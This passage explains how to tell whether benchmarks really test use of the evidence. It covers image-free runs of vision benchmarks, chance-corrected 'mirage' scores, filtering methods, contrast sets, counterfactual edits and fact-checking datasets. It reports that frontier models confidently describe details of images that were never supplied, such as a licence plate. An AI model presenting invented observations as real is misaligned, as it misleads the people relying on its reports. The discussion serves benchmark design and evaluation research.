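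In these cases the models may be neglecting the question more than the image. When Abhinandan and colleagues blocked Qwen3-VL from attending directly to the question as it answered, its accuracy did not fall if the question had come first. Blocking attention to the image lowered its accuracy by 9.6 points. A low group score can therefore come from neglecting either the question or the image, so it helps to count separately how often a model gets both photographs right for a question and both questions right for a photograph. Nearly all the models tested on *NaturalBench* did worse on the first count, mainly because they repeated an answer when the photograph changed.

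Other researchers have since reused the format. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) introduces *NatConBench*, an older benchmark automatically converted into groups of this kind. Zhang and colleagues applied the simpler design, one question with two images, to microscope slides of tumours. They could not edit such slides convincingly, so they paired real slides from two patients with the same type of cancer. One patient's report recorded a finding, such as dead tissue, and the other's recorded its absence. Both slides came from the same hospital or laboratory, so a model was less able to use differences in staining and scanning as cues.

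A medical report describes the whole specimen, but a slide shows only one thin section of it, so even a perfect reader would sometimes give the same answer for both slides in a pair. Pairs of dog photographs don't have this problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at pairs where the model gave the two slides different answers and one of those answers was correct for the slide with the finding. Their own model, trained on such pairs, gave that answer to the correct slide in 65.5% of these cases, compared with 59.1% before this training and 50% by chance.

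## Image benchmarks given to frontier models without the images

Deleting the images from an existing benchmark takes almost no work, whereas a designer has to find or make a second image for every paired question. In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues deleted the images from six benchmarks and tested four models that were then at the frontier: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Three of the benchmarks are medical or biological: VQA-RAD uses radiology scans, MicroVQA uses microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM uses expert-level medical cases. MMMU-Pro covers university subjects, and Video-MMMU and Video-MME ask about videos.

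Each model took each benchmark with and without the images. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so a model could be told to answer "based on the microscopy image" when there was no image. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with them. This share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones near the top.

The models often answered as if they could see an image. Asadi and colleagues call these invented images mirages. In a separate test of 200 questions about nonexistent images, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave one and added that the plate was from Texas. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, an instruction common in benchmark prompts, raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

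### Asking a model to guess

Designers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with the unchanged prompt, using GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. The model was less accurate on all three when asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it was more accurate with the unchanged prompt in 23 of the 30 subjects and less accurate in only 5.

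The usual check, which asks a model to guess without the image, is too lenient. If a model can answer a question without the image under the normal prompt but fails when asked to guess, the question passes the check and enters the benchmark. It can then raise the score of a model that never needed the image. Designers should at least run the check with the exact prompt used in the real test, and preferably try several prompts and use the highest score.

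Including the benchmark's name in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without the images on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which suggests that the model retained some information about them from training.

Asadi and colleagues think that a model reasons cautiously from the obvious content of the question when it treats its answer as a guess, and otherwise also draws on hidden patterns. They acknowledge inferring this from the scores. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest that there are two kinds of mirage: a model may work out the answer from the text, or it may form an internal representation of a false image and answer from that. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models. The classifiers could distinguish answers that stayed nearly the same without the image from answers to questions that the model declined to answer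 without it. They worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain little text to reason from.

Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that cleaning up a benchmark's text cannot prevent the second kind of mirage. This matters more for improving models than for judging a benchmark, because an imagined scan contains no information about the real one. If a model that imagines scans answers correctly more often than chance, the information must have come from the prompt or the model's training.

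### Correcting the mirage score for chance

Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score as a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. The score makes no allowance for lucky guesses. With four options, a model that knows nothing gets 25% right. If another model scores 45% without images and 60% with them, its mirage score is 75%, but measured from the chance level it kept only 20 points out of 35:

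(45 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 57%

The problem is worst for yes-or-no questions, which make up the version of VQA-RAD in the study. A model that read every scan perfectly and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 50%. If it got only 70% right with the scans, its score would be 71%. This probably explains some, but not all, of the medical benchmarks' apparent weakness, because MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM have five options per question, while MMMU-Pro and Video-MME have four and Video-MMMU mixes multiple-choice and open questions.

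Asadi and colleagues give the number of blind successes for three models on three of the benchmarks, which is enough to calculate both versions of the score:

| Benchmark (chance) | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (25%) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
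| MedXpertQA-MM (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

The correction lowers the average from 63% to 47%. This is still a serious problem for benchmarks meant to test vision, especially MMMU-Pro, whose designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. But the figures do not support the paper's statement that accuracy without the images was always larger than the further gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without the images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without the images and gained 39.9 points.

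The correction assumes that every option is equally likely to be right. If one letter is right more often than the others, the score for always choosing that letter is a better baseline than chance.

### Deleting the questions that models answered blind

Asadi and colleagues also propose a way to repair existing benchmarks, which they call B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison without the images.
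2. Delete each question that at least one of them got right.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any available training data, and delete whatever it gets right as well.
4. Test the models with images on the remaining questions.

They applied this to GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, without the third step. It removed about three quarters of each benchmark, but lucky guesses alone would have removed a large share. A model that guesses among four options gets a question wrong with probability 0.75, so three models guessing independently all get it wrong with probability 0.75³, or 0.42. The procedure would therefore remove about 58% of the questions from a sound test.

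| Benchmark | Options | Questions before | Questions after | Removed | Removed if all three only guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 1,730 | 428 | 75.3% | 57.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 2,000 | 514 | 74.3% | 48.8% |
| MicroVQA | 5 | 1,042 | 240 | 77.0% | 48.8% |

Adding models makes this worse. Ten models guessing among five options would delete 89% of a sound test.

If MicroVQA had a fixed set of flawed questions, the three models should have tended to get the same ones right without the images. Together, their blind successes deleted 77% of the benchmark. They would have deleted 79% if each model's successes had fallen on random questions, so the overlap was only slightly greater than chance would produce. The overlap was larger on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, where random successes would have deleted 82% and 85%, respectively.

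On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 got 15.4% right with the images, Gemini 2.5 Pro 22.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 23.2%. Guessing among five options should give 20%, but the filter itself can push a model below chance, because it deletes the questions that the model guessed correctly without the images.

Suppose a valid test has 100 five-option questions, and a model can read half of the images. When it can't read an image, it makes the same guess as it would without one. With images, it gets 50 questions right by reading and 10 by luck, a score of 60%. Without images, it gets 20 right by luck, including 10 whose images it can read. Deleting these 20 questions leaves 40 whose images it can read and 40 that it will guess wrong, so its score drops to 50%. A model that couldn't read any of the images would drop from 20% to zero.

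GPT-5.1's 15.4% is therefore not evidence that it reads microscope images worse than a random guesser. The published figures imply that, with images, it got about 75% of the deleted questions right. Part of the difference may come from repeated guesses, and part from the remaining questions being harder. Some of the remaining questions may also have wrong answer keys. A model rarely gets such a question right, so the filter tends to keep it. If 5% of the original questions had wrong keys, they could make up to a fifth of the 240 that remain.

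Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are meaningful only for comparing the models used in the filtering. Even these comparisons are uncertain. The ranking changed on two benchmarks, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, where GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place. After filtering, the two models were about 5 questions apart on MMMU-Pro and 10 on MedXpertQA-MM, which is well within sampling error.

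A fairer filter would use models outside the comparison. It would also run each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, so that a single lucky guess would not remove the question.

### Training on the test's own text

A blind run only shows what a model already knows or can infer. To see what a model could learn from a benchmark's wording, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test, also without X-rays, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data probably did not include the benchmark.

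This result shows that a model can score higher than a radiologist on ReXVQA without looking at an X-ray. It does not show that the small model knows more about chest disease, because the radiologists had not studied thousands of ReXVQA answers as the small model had. It also does not show how the frontier models answered.

This is the hypothesis-only baseline applied to images, and it needs training data. Most benchmarks for models that handle images have only a test portion. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, therefore recommend that designers use the test portion itself, before release:

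1. Divide the questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions, options and right answers from four of the parts.
3. Score it on the fifth part, which it has not seen.
4. Repeat this until every part has served as the unseen one, and compare the overall score with that of the same model before training.

The procedure is cheap. For a benchmark of 5,130 questions, it took about 36 minutes on one GPU. These are the results for Qwen2-7B, a text-only model with about 7 billion parameters:

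| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability that the model gave to the right option. For numerical questions, it depends on how close the answer was.

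The questions in VSI-Bench are about distances, sizes and numbers of objects in videos of indoor scenes, and most were generated from templates. More than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". Dishwashers hardly vary in size, so a model can learn their size from a few other questions. In CV-Bench, which also uses templates, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 that mention one.

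An ordinary blind run can miss such patterns. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, almost the same as on MMStar, a benchmark whose designers selected questions that need the image. Training then raised the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and the MMStar score by 5.4.

GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, correctly without the images, but Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from the benchmark's text. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge that models already have, which could include remembered test questions. The evidence is not entirely clear, because Qwen2-7B's gain was −0.7 points when averaging probabilities but 5.4 points when counting right answers. A stronger model might also find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed. Still, the contrast with VSI-Bench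 is large, and the two benchmarks need different repairs. Making the answers less predictable could help VSI-Bench but would do little for MMMU, since the models already know many of its answers.

Even models that don't train on test answers may train on similar questions. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made from other scenes with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the apparent progress in spatial understanding did not require the videos.

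Brown and colleagues then removed 54% of VSI-Bench, using rules based on how predictable the answers were. The fine-tuned model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell only from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap between them grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same share at random left the gap at 12.4, which shows that the choice of questions mattered. B-Clean was not compared with random removal. On MMMU, where there was little to learn, removing the 100 most suspicious questions worked no better than removing 100 at random. Brown and colleagues did not repeat their audit on the reduced VSI-Bench, so they could have missed new patterns created by the deletions.

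### Benchmarks that pass, and partly pass

A benchmark that models fail without images may still require little of the information in those images. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that seven open models fell to near chance without images on three benchmarks, including the yes-or-no test POPE. But when they randomly deleted three quarters of the units a model uses to represent an image, accuracy on POPE hardly changed. The remaining units may have carried some information about the deleted ones, so they also edited the images. When they replaced the object in question with something unrelated, six models still answered that the original object was there in 27–63% of cases, a kind of failure that testing without images cannot reveal.

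*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) presents 522 questions about photographs and videos that people can answer without special knowledge. One asks whether a musician could reach out and touch the director without standing up. Models answer in their own words, and a grader compares each answer with a list of required facts. People got 93.1% right. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6% right with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. In three attempts without them, it answered 67 questions correctly at least once but only 4 every time, so most of these successes were probably luck, often on questions with two possible answers.

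The instructions for the blind run told the model not to guess if it lacked information, so the true blind score may be higher than 6.6%, although lucky guesses are less likely with free-form answers than with a list of options. Running the blind test with the normal instructions would settle this.

*OmniVCBench*, from September 2026, only partly passes. It asks about figures from cell-biology papers, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a sample of 300 questions with six options each, where chance is 16.7%. Without the figures, LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 24.0% and Qwen3-VL-2B 21.7%, slightly more than the 23.0% and 20.3% they scored with them. These small models were not far above chance in either condition, so the lack of a drop mainly shows that they got little from the figures. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because it scored 57.3% with the figures and 34.7% without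 them, so it kept about 44% of its advantage over chance. The source papers appeared between 2011 and 2017, so the model may have learned some of their findings in training.

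## Contrast sets: small expert edits that change the right answer

Deleting the questions that models can answer without the evidence makes a benchmark smaller, and the remaining questions may have other faults. Gardner and colleagues suggested adding items instead. The dataset's designers make small edits to existing test items, usually changing the right answer. Each edited item keeps most of the original wording, and with it most of the cues. A model that relied on those cues will tend to repeat its old answer even when the edit has made it wrong.

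"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" recommends that a dataset's designers write the edits themselves before releasing it, because they know best what the dataset should test. They shouldn't look at a model's answers while editing, or the contrast set will end up targeting that model's quirks.

### Local decision boundaries

A decision boundary usually means the line or surface that separates one label from another. Gardner and colleagues instead use the term for the whole assignment of right labels *y* to inputs *x*. The local decision boundary around a test item *x* consists of every input close to *x*, together with its right label:

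{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε}

Here *d* measures the distance between two inputs, and ε is the cutoff for counting them as close. A contrast set is any sample from this collection. A model passes the set if it gets every member right, and contrast consistency is the share of sets it passes. In the published results, the original item counts as a member. Gardner and colleagues give no formula for *d* or value for ε, and rely on the experts' judgment for both.

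One of their examples comes from MATRES, a dataset about the order of events in news articles. The question is whether "followed" happened before or after "picked":

| Sentence | Right answer | Rule 1: events happen in the order of the text | Rule 2: careers follow selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut. | after | before (wrong) | after |
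| Once Colonel Collins was picked as a NASA astronaut, she followed a normal progression. | after | after | after |
| Colonel Collins followed a normal progression before she was picked as a NASA astronaut. | before | before | after (wrong) |

The first edit reorders the clauses without changing the answer. The second replaces "once" with "before", which reverses the answer. Rule 2 is an evidence-blind predictor because it uses only what usually happens in a career. Each rule gets two of the three items right, but neither passes the set.

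A cruder rule that answers "before" if the sentence contains that word, and "after" otherwise, does pass. It would fail if the sentence said that Collins was picked before she followed a normal progression, but the set has no such edit. A contrast set covers only the small changes that its writers thought to make to items already in the dataset.

### Editing the question or the evidence

Paired items limit the score of a model that ignores the evidence only when the question stays the same and the evidence changes. Many contrast sets don't meet this condition. For BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the experts edited the questions. According to one paragraph, every US president since John Adams has lived in the White House. The original question is whether the president lives there, and the edited one is whether George Washington did. A model that has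 memorized these facts can answer both without the paragraph, so a high score on this set doesn't show that the model used the evidence.

ROPES, in which a model applies a background passage to a new situation, comes closer to testing whether the model uses its evidence. One edit changes a hormone that makes plants grow into one that makes them stop growing, so relying on remembered biology now leads to the wrong answer. In NLVR2, a model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true, and experts edited both sentences and photographs. One sentence described two chow dogs standing face to face. The experts changed the dogs to cats in one version of the sentence, and in another version of the example they replaced a photograph.

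### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues wrote about 5,900 edited items, in about 4,300 sets, for ten datasets. They tested models that were at or near the best of the time, most of them fine-tuned from pretrained language models such as BERT and RoBERTa. For four datasets, they also tested themselves on at least 100 original items and their edited versions, without letting anyone answer their own edits. All scores are percentages:

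| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency | People, original / edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 / 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 / 90.3 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic on a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | |
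| NLVR2 | Is a sentence about two photographs true? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | |
| MATRES | Which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | |
| Quoref | Who or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 / 88.4 |
| UD English | Grammatical analysis | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | |
| ROPES | Applying a passage to a situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 / 73.0 |
| MC-TACO | Is a duration or frequency plausible? | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | |

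The models' scores fell more than people's did on all four datasets with human scores. But people's scores fell 6.8 points on Quoref, so some of the model's 15-point drop there probably comes from the edited items being harder. DROP has no human scores, and some of its edits add a reasoning step. But the model scored higher on those edits (67.5) than on edits that only reordered events (47.3), so the extra steps don't explain why its score fell.

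A low consistency score can simply reflect low accuracy. On IMDb, independent errors would give a consistency of 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%, close to the actual 77.8%. The result is more revealing for the parser, which had to decide which word a phrase attaches to. In "demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase attaches to "talks", but in "demanded talks with great urgency" it attaches to "demanded". Independent errors would give a consistency of 30%, but the parser scored 17.3%. It got exactly one sentence right in 76% of pairs, as happens when a model chooses the same attachment both times.

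Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. Grammatical edits took 10 to 15 minutes each, because the experts could make natural-sounding edits to only a small fraction of the sentences. Film reviews are long, and three people spent about 70 hours on 588 of them.

### Edited data for training

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had paid online workers to make similar edits, which they used for training as well as testing. The workers rewrote positive film reviews to be negative and negative ones to be positive, without unnecessary changes. For SNLI, they revised either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels. Workers took about five minutes to revise a review and about four to revise a sentence, and the project cost $10,778.

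These are the sentiment results for a simple word-counting classifier (a support vector machine) and for BERT:

| Training reviews | Simple, original | Simple, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

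The simple classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on edited ones. It had learned, for example, to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. The workers left such words in place while reversing the verdict. Training on both kinds of review removed these associations but lowered the classifier's score on original reviews by one or two points. BERT had much less of a problem even when trained only on original reviews.

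The drops on SNLI were larger. BERT trained on the full half-million pairs scored 90.4% on ordinary pairs, 74.3% on pairs with revised hypotheses and 54.3% on pairs with revised premises. BERT trained only on pairs with revised premises scored 66.3% on such pairs and 50.6% on ordinary SNLI.

A classifier that saw only the hypotheses fell from 69.0% to 15.4%, far below chance, when the premises were new. Each hypothesis has two new premises, which give it the two labels it didn't have before. The classifier gives the same answer for both, so it gets both wrong if it had the original label right, and exactly one right otherwise. Its expected score is therefore (100 − 69)/2, or 15.5%. BERT scored 54.3%, far above that, so it was using the premises, although less reliably than its score on ordinary items suggested.

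### Why no single word should predict the answer

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) offers a theory of what the edits should achieve. It defines a competency problem as one in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, carries any information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means *p*(*y*|*xᵢ*) = 0.5 for every word *xᵢ*. A test of reading should not reward a model for spotting "amazing", because a competent reader knows that the word also appears in sarcastic and negated sentences. The word does suggest a positive review, though, and a company sorting real reviews should use it.

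Ordinary annotation makes such correlations very likely. Suppose a worker who comes across a negative review containing "amazing" throws it out with probability *r* and draws another. Among reviews with the word, positive ones all survive and a share 1 − *r* of negative ones do, so the proportion of positive reviews becomes

1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.2, this is 55.6%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the proportion unchanged but makes it easier to detect. If *p̂* is the observed proportion among *n* reviews with the word, the test statistic is

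*z* = (*p̂* − 0.5) / √(0.25/*n*)

For a word with a proportion of 55.6%, *z* is about 1.1 with 100 reviews and 11 with 10,000. After a strict correction for testing 28,000 words, the threshold is about 5, which the word would reach with roughly 2,000 reviews.

The test flagged many more words in SNLI than earlier studies had found, using a baseline of one third because the dataset has three labels. Its strongest results for the neutral label were "for" and "to", common words that are slightly associated with that label. Models had learned associations like these. When a trained model was given a single word, it assigned "entailment" a probability 14.7 points higher for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. However, single-word inputs are very unnatural, and a word may have less influence in a full sentence.

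### Traces left by the edits

Edits can also introduce cues. BERT distinguished edited film reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. On SNLI, however, its accuracy was within three points of what it would get by always giving the most common answer. The workers often reversed a review's sentiment with obvious words such as "great" or "bad". This may be why the simple classifier scored 91.2% when trained and tested on edited reviews, compared with 80.0% for original ones.

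Knowing that a review is an edit helps a model predict its label only if the model also knows the old cues. If "horror" usually goes with a negative label and every edit reverses the label, an edited review with "horror" is usually positive. The reversed answer frequencies in VQA-CP create the same weakness. This weakness affects accuracy on edited items alone much more than consistency, because to pass a whole set this way, a model has to recognise which member is the edit.

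Gardner, Merrill and colleagues show that, under strong independence assumptions, the practical way to remove single-word cues by editing is to have about half the edits change the label. The expert edits to BoolQ came fairly close to that proportion, and almost none of the words in the edited questions predicted the answer better than chance would explain, though a weak correlation could go undetected in a few hundred questions. On IMDb, where every edit changed the label, the correlations in the edited reviews were as strong as before. A designer can follow this advice and still have pairs with different answers by including edits like the reordered clauses in the Collins example.

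Training on edited examples can also teach a model to ignore features that matter. Workers making minimal edits may change only a few of these features, so the others appear unchanged under both labels. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses this risk with a linear model.

### Expert edits of mathematics problems

More recent models can rely on a remembered solution instead of a surface cue. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 PhD students edit 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The students changed the answer to each problem in two ways, with a simple edit that the original method still solves and a hard edit that needs another method.

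One problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a fixed order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The answer drops to 1/36 because the second presenter has to be in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12.

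OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original problems, 95.0% after simple edits and 78.5% after hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4% on the same three sets. The hard edits were designed to make the problems more difficult, so the drop overstates the effect of memorization. When Huang and colleagues read 20 of each model's errors, they attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorized methods. These models are from 2024, and newer ones would probably do much better.

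### Edits written by language models

In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, Lin (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 3,000 edited SNLI items in 90 minutes. ELECTRA-small scored 89.0% on the ordinary test and 83.2% on the edited items. After training on the edited items, it scored 90.6% on them, but it had already seen the answers. Its gain on a second set of edits, from 85.0% to 87.9%, is better evidence of improvement. Gemini edited only the hypotheses, so a model might still succeed on the set without using the premises. Checking for this requires a hypothesis-only baseline, particularly since language models tend to repeat themselves when they write hypotheses.

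Lin checked only a tenth of the items by hand and reported no error rate. The error rate can depend heavily on the task, as Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Truth or Twist?*, where 90 people labelled edits by five open models. The label had changed in all the SNLI edits, but in only 62–87% of the news articles and 42–73% of the film-review sentences, depending on the model and the prompting method. These figures include changes to the wrong label. Automatic checking could not replace the human labels, because even the best judge model's estimates were off by 22.8 points on average.

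Stronger models also make mistakes when editing. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a language model damaged the reasoning in scientific papers to test automated reviewers. Human checkers found that 90.2% of the edits made the paper unsound and 79.4% were minimal. For *UNMASK*, a language model removed suspected cues while trying to preserve the right label, and a human reviewer found the label intact in 94 of 100 cases. Five of the six failures were in language inference, where the label tended to change to neutral.

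A plausible edit can still leave the correct answer unchanged. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a model that had to edit medical questions so that a different option became correct. In one question, doubling a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg rightly doubled the dose of heparin, a blood thinner. In another, the model changed a man to a 24-year-old woman, but the correct answer stayed the same.

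A model is also a poor check on its own edits. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to rewrite multiple-choice questions so that "none of the above" became correct, and then to answer the rewritten questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement between edit and answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, Claude Opus 4.5 0.31 and GPT-5.2 0.13. A disagreement doesn't show whether the edit or the answer was wrong, and a model's answer can also match a bad edit.

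Templates avoid most labelling errors, but the items can be too easy. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) has 163 generated pairs of sentences in a mix of Hindi and English. In most of the pairs that contain a slur, one sentence uses it against a woman and the other condemns its use. Two simple classifiers both had an accuracy of 76.7%, but one got 62.6% of pairs right and the other 52.8%. Part of this difference may come from 90 unpaired sentences, which count only towards accuracy. A frontier model got every pair right, so the set can't be used to rank the strongest models.

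Wrong labels lower consistency more than accuracy. If 10% of edits have the wrong label, a perfect model gets at most about 90% of pairs right, and with five edits per set it passes only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the sets. Designers who use model-written edits should therefore check every label. For PERSPECTRUM, a checker needed about a minute per item. At that rate, one person would need 50 hours to check the 3,000 items that Gemini wrote in 90 minutes.

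## Fact-checking: removing or shuffling the evidence

Fact-checking models usually choose between three verdicts: supported, refuted and not enough information. If a designer removes the evidence, "not enough information" becomes the correct answer, whereas on most other tests the model would have to guess.

In *FEVER*, "did not" was only one of several phrases that predicted the verdict. Schuster and colleagues found that when "yet to", "failed to" or "refused to" occurred in a training claim, the verdict was "refuted" 87–90% of the time. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports results without the not-enough-information claims, which leaves two possible verdicts. RoBERTa classified 79.1% of the remaining claims correctly from the claim alone and 92.2% with the evidence.

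### Evidence on both sides of a claim

The claims and passages about Magic Johnson come from the symmetric test set, which Schuster and colleagues built from 239 *FEVER* items that NSMN, the leading system at the time, had answered correctly. Each item became a group of four, as in this example, where the English actor is the original and the American actor is new:

| | Passage: Roth is an English actor | Passage: Roth is an American actor |
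|---|---|---|
| **Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor** | supported | refuted |
| **Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor** | refuted | supported |

Every claim and every passage appears once with each verdict, so a model can't tell the verdict from either one alone. The full set has 956 items. Two people relabelled 285 of them and agreed with the intended verdict in 94% of cases.

NSMN scored 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted claims and 58.7% on the new items. BERT fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. The right baseline for the new scores may be 33% rather than the 50% expected from guessing, because they leave out the original items. Suppose they cover all three new combinations in each group of four. A model that ignored the passage but got the original item right would get the old claim wrong with the new passage and the new claim right with exactly one of the two passages, so it would score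 33%. The original items were selected because NSMN got them right, so its 58.7% suggests that it often did use the passage.

Writing false passages by hand is slow, and Wikipedia's edit history already contains many pairs of sentences that disagree about a fact. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, used it to build a much larger dataset, VitaminC:

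1. They collected about 200 million revisions and used a classifier to pick 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to change a fact.
2. Annotators kept the 107,000 where the edit really did so, and dropped those that only changed the wording.
3. For each remaining edit, annotators wrote one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another claim for which the reverse holds. If an edit only added or removed a fact, they wrote a single claim.

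One edit in VitaminC changed the reported sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. Annotators wrote one claim that Prius sold fewer than 5 million units and another that it sold more. They avoided copying exact figures where they could, so a model cannot rely on finding the same number in the claim and the evidence. VitaminC has about 489,000 items, including 163,000 made from *FEVER* in the same way as the symmetric set.

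A large version of ALBERT, a pretrained language model, scored 96.5% on *FEVER* after training on it, but only 58.6% on the real Wikipedia revisions, where always answering "supported" would score 50.2%. Some of the drop probably comes from unfamiliar material, since many revisions concern numbers. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised the score on real revisions to 88.9%, while the *FEVER* score fell slightly to 96.1%.

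Schuster and colleagues also counted how often a model changed its verdict on a *FEVER* claim when the evidence was replaced by a contrasting passage. A smaller ALBERT did so in 56% of cases after training on *FEVER* and in 86% after training on both datasets.

VitaminC is much easier for current models. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the VitaminC claims whose verdict depends on a number. Without special training, it got 91.0% of items and 84.3% of pairs right, even though 6% of its replies were unreadable and counted as errors.

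They also fine-tuned the model on claims with altered numbers, keeping the evidence fixed. It reached 97.5% accuracy on that task, but its pair accuracy on VitaminC, where the evidence changes, fell to 54.5%. It accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim of more than $25 million, apparently because it had learned to check whether two numbers were roughly equal. Training on VitaminC's altered evidence instead raised pair accuracy to 96.6%, and training on both kinds of change raised it to 97.2%. A model can therefore learn to notice one kind of mismatch between claim and evidence while getting worse at noticing another.

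Removing training items with duplicate claims can also break up pairs by accident. Aarnes and Setty's software normally did this, which would have cut 16,000 VitaminC items to 7,987 by deleting one member of almost every pair.

### Abstaining when evidence is missing

Deleting evidence takes less work than writing or finding a contrary passage. The model is then expected to abstain by answering "not enough information", but this is only right if the remaining text is insufficient. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) asked people to check whether it was.

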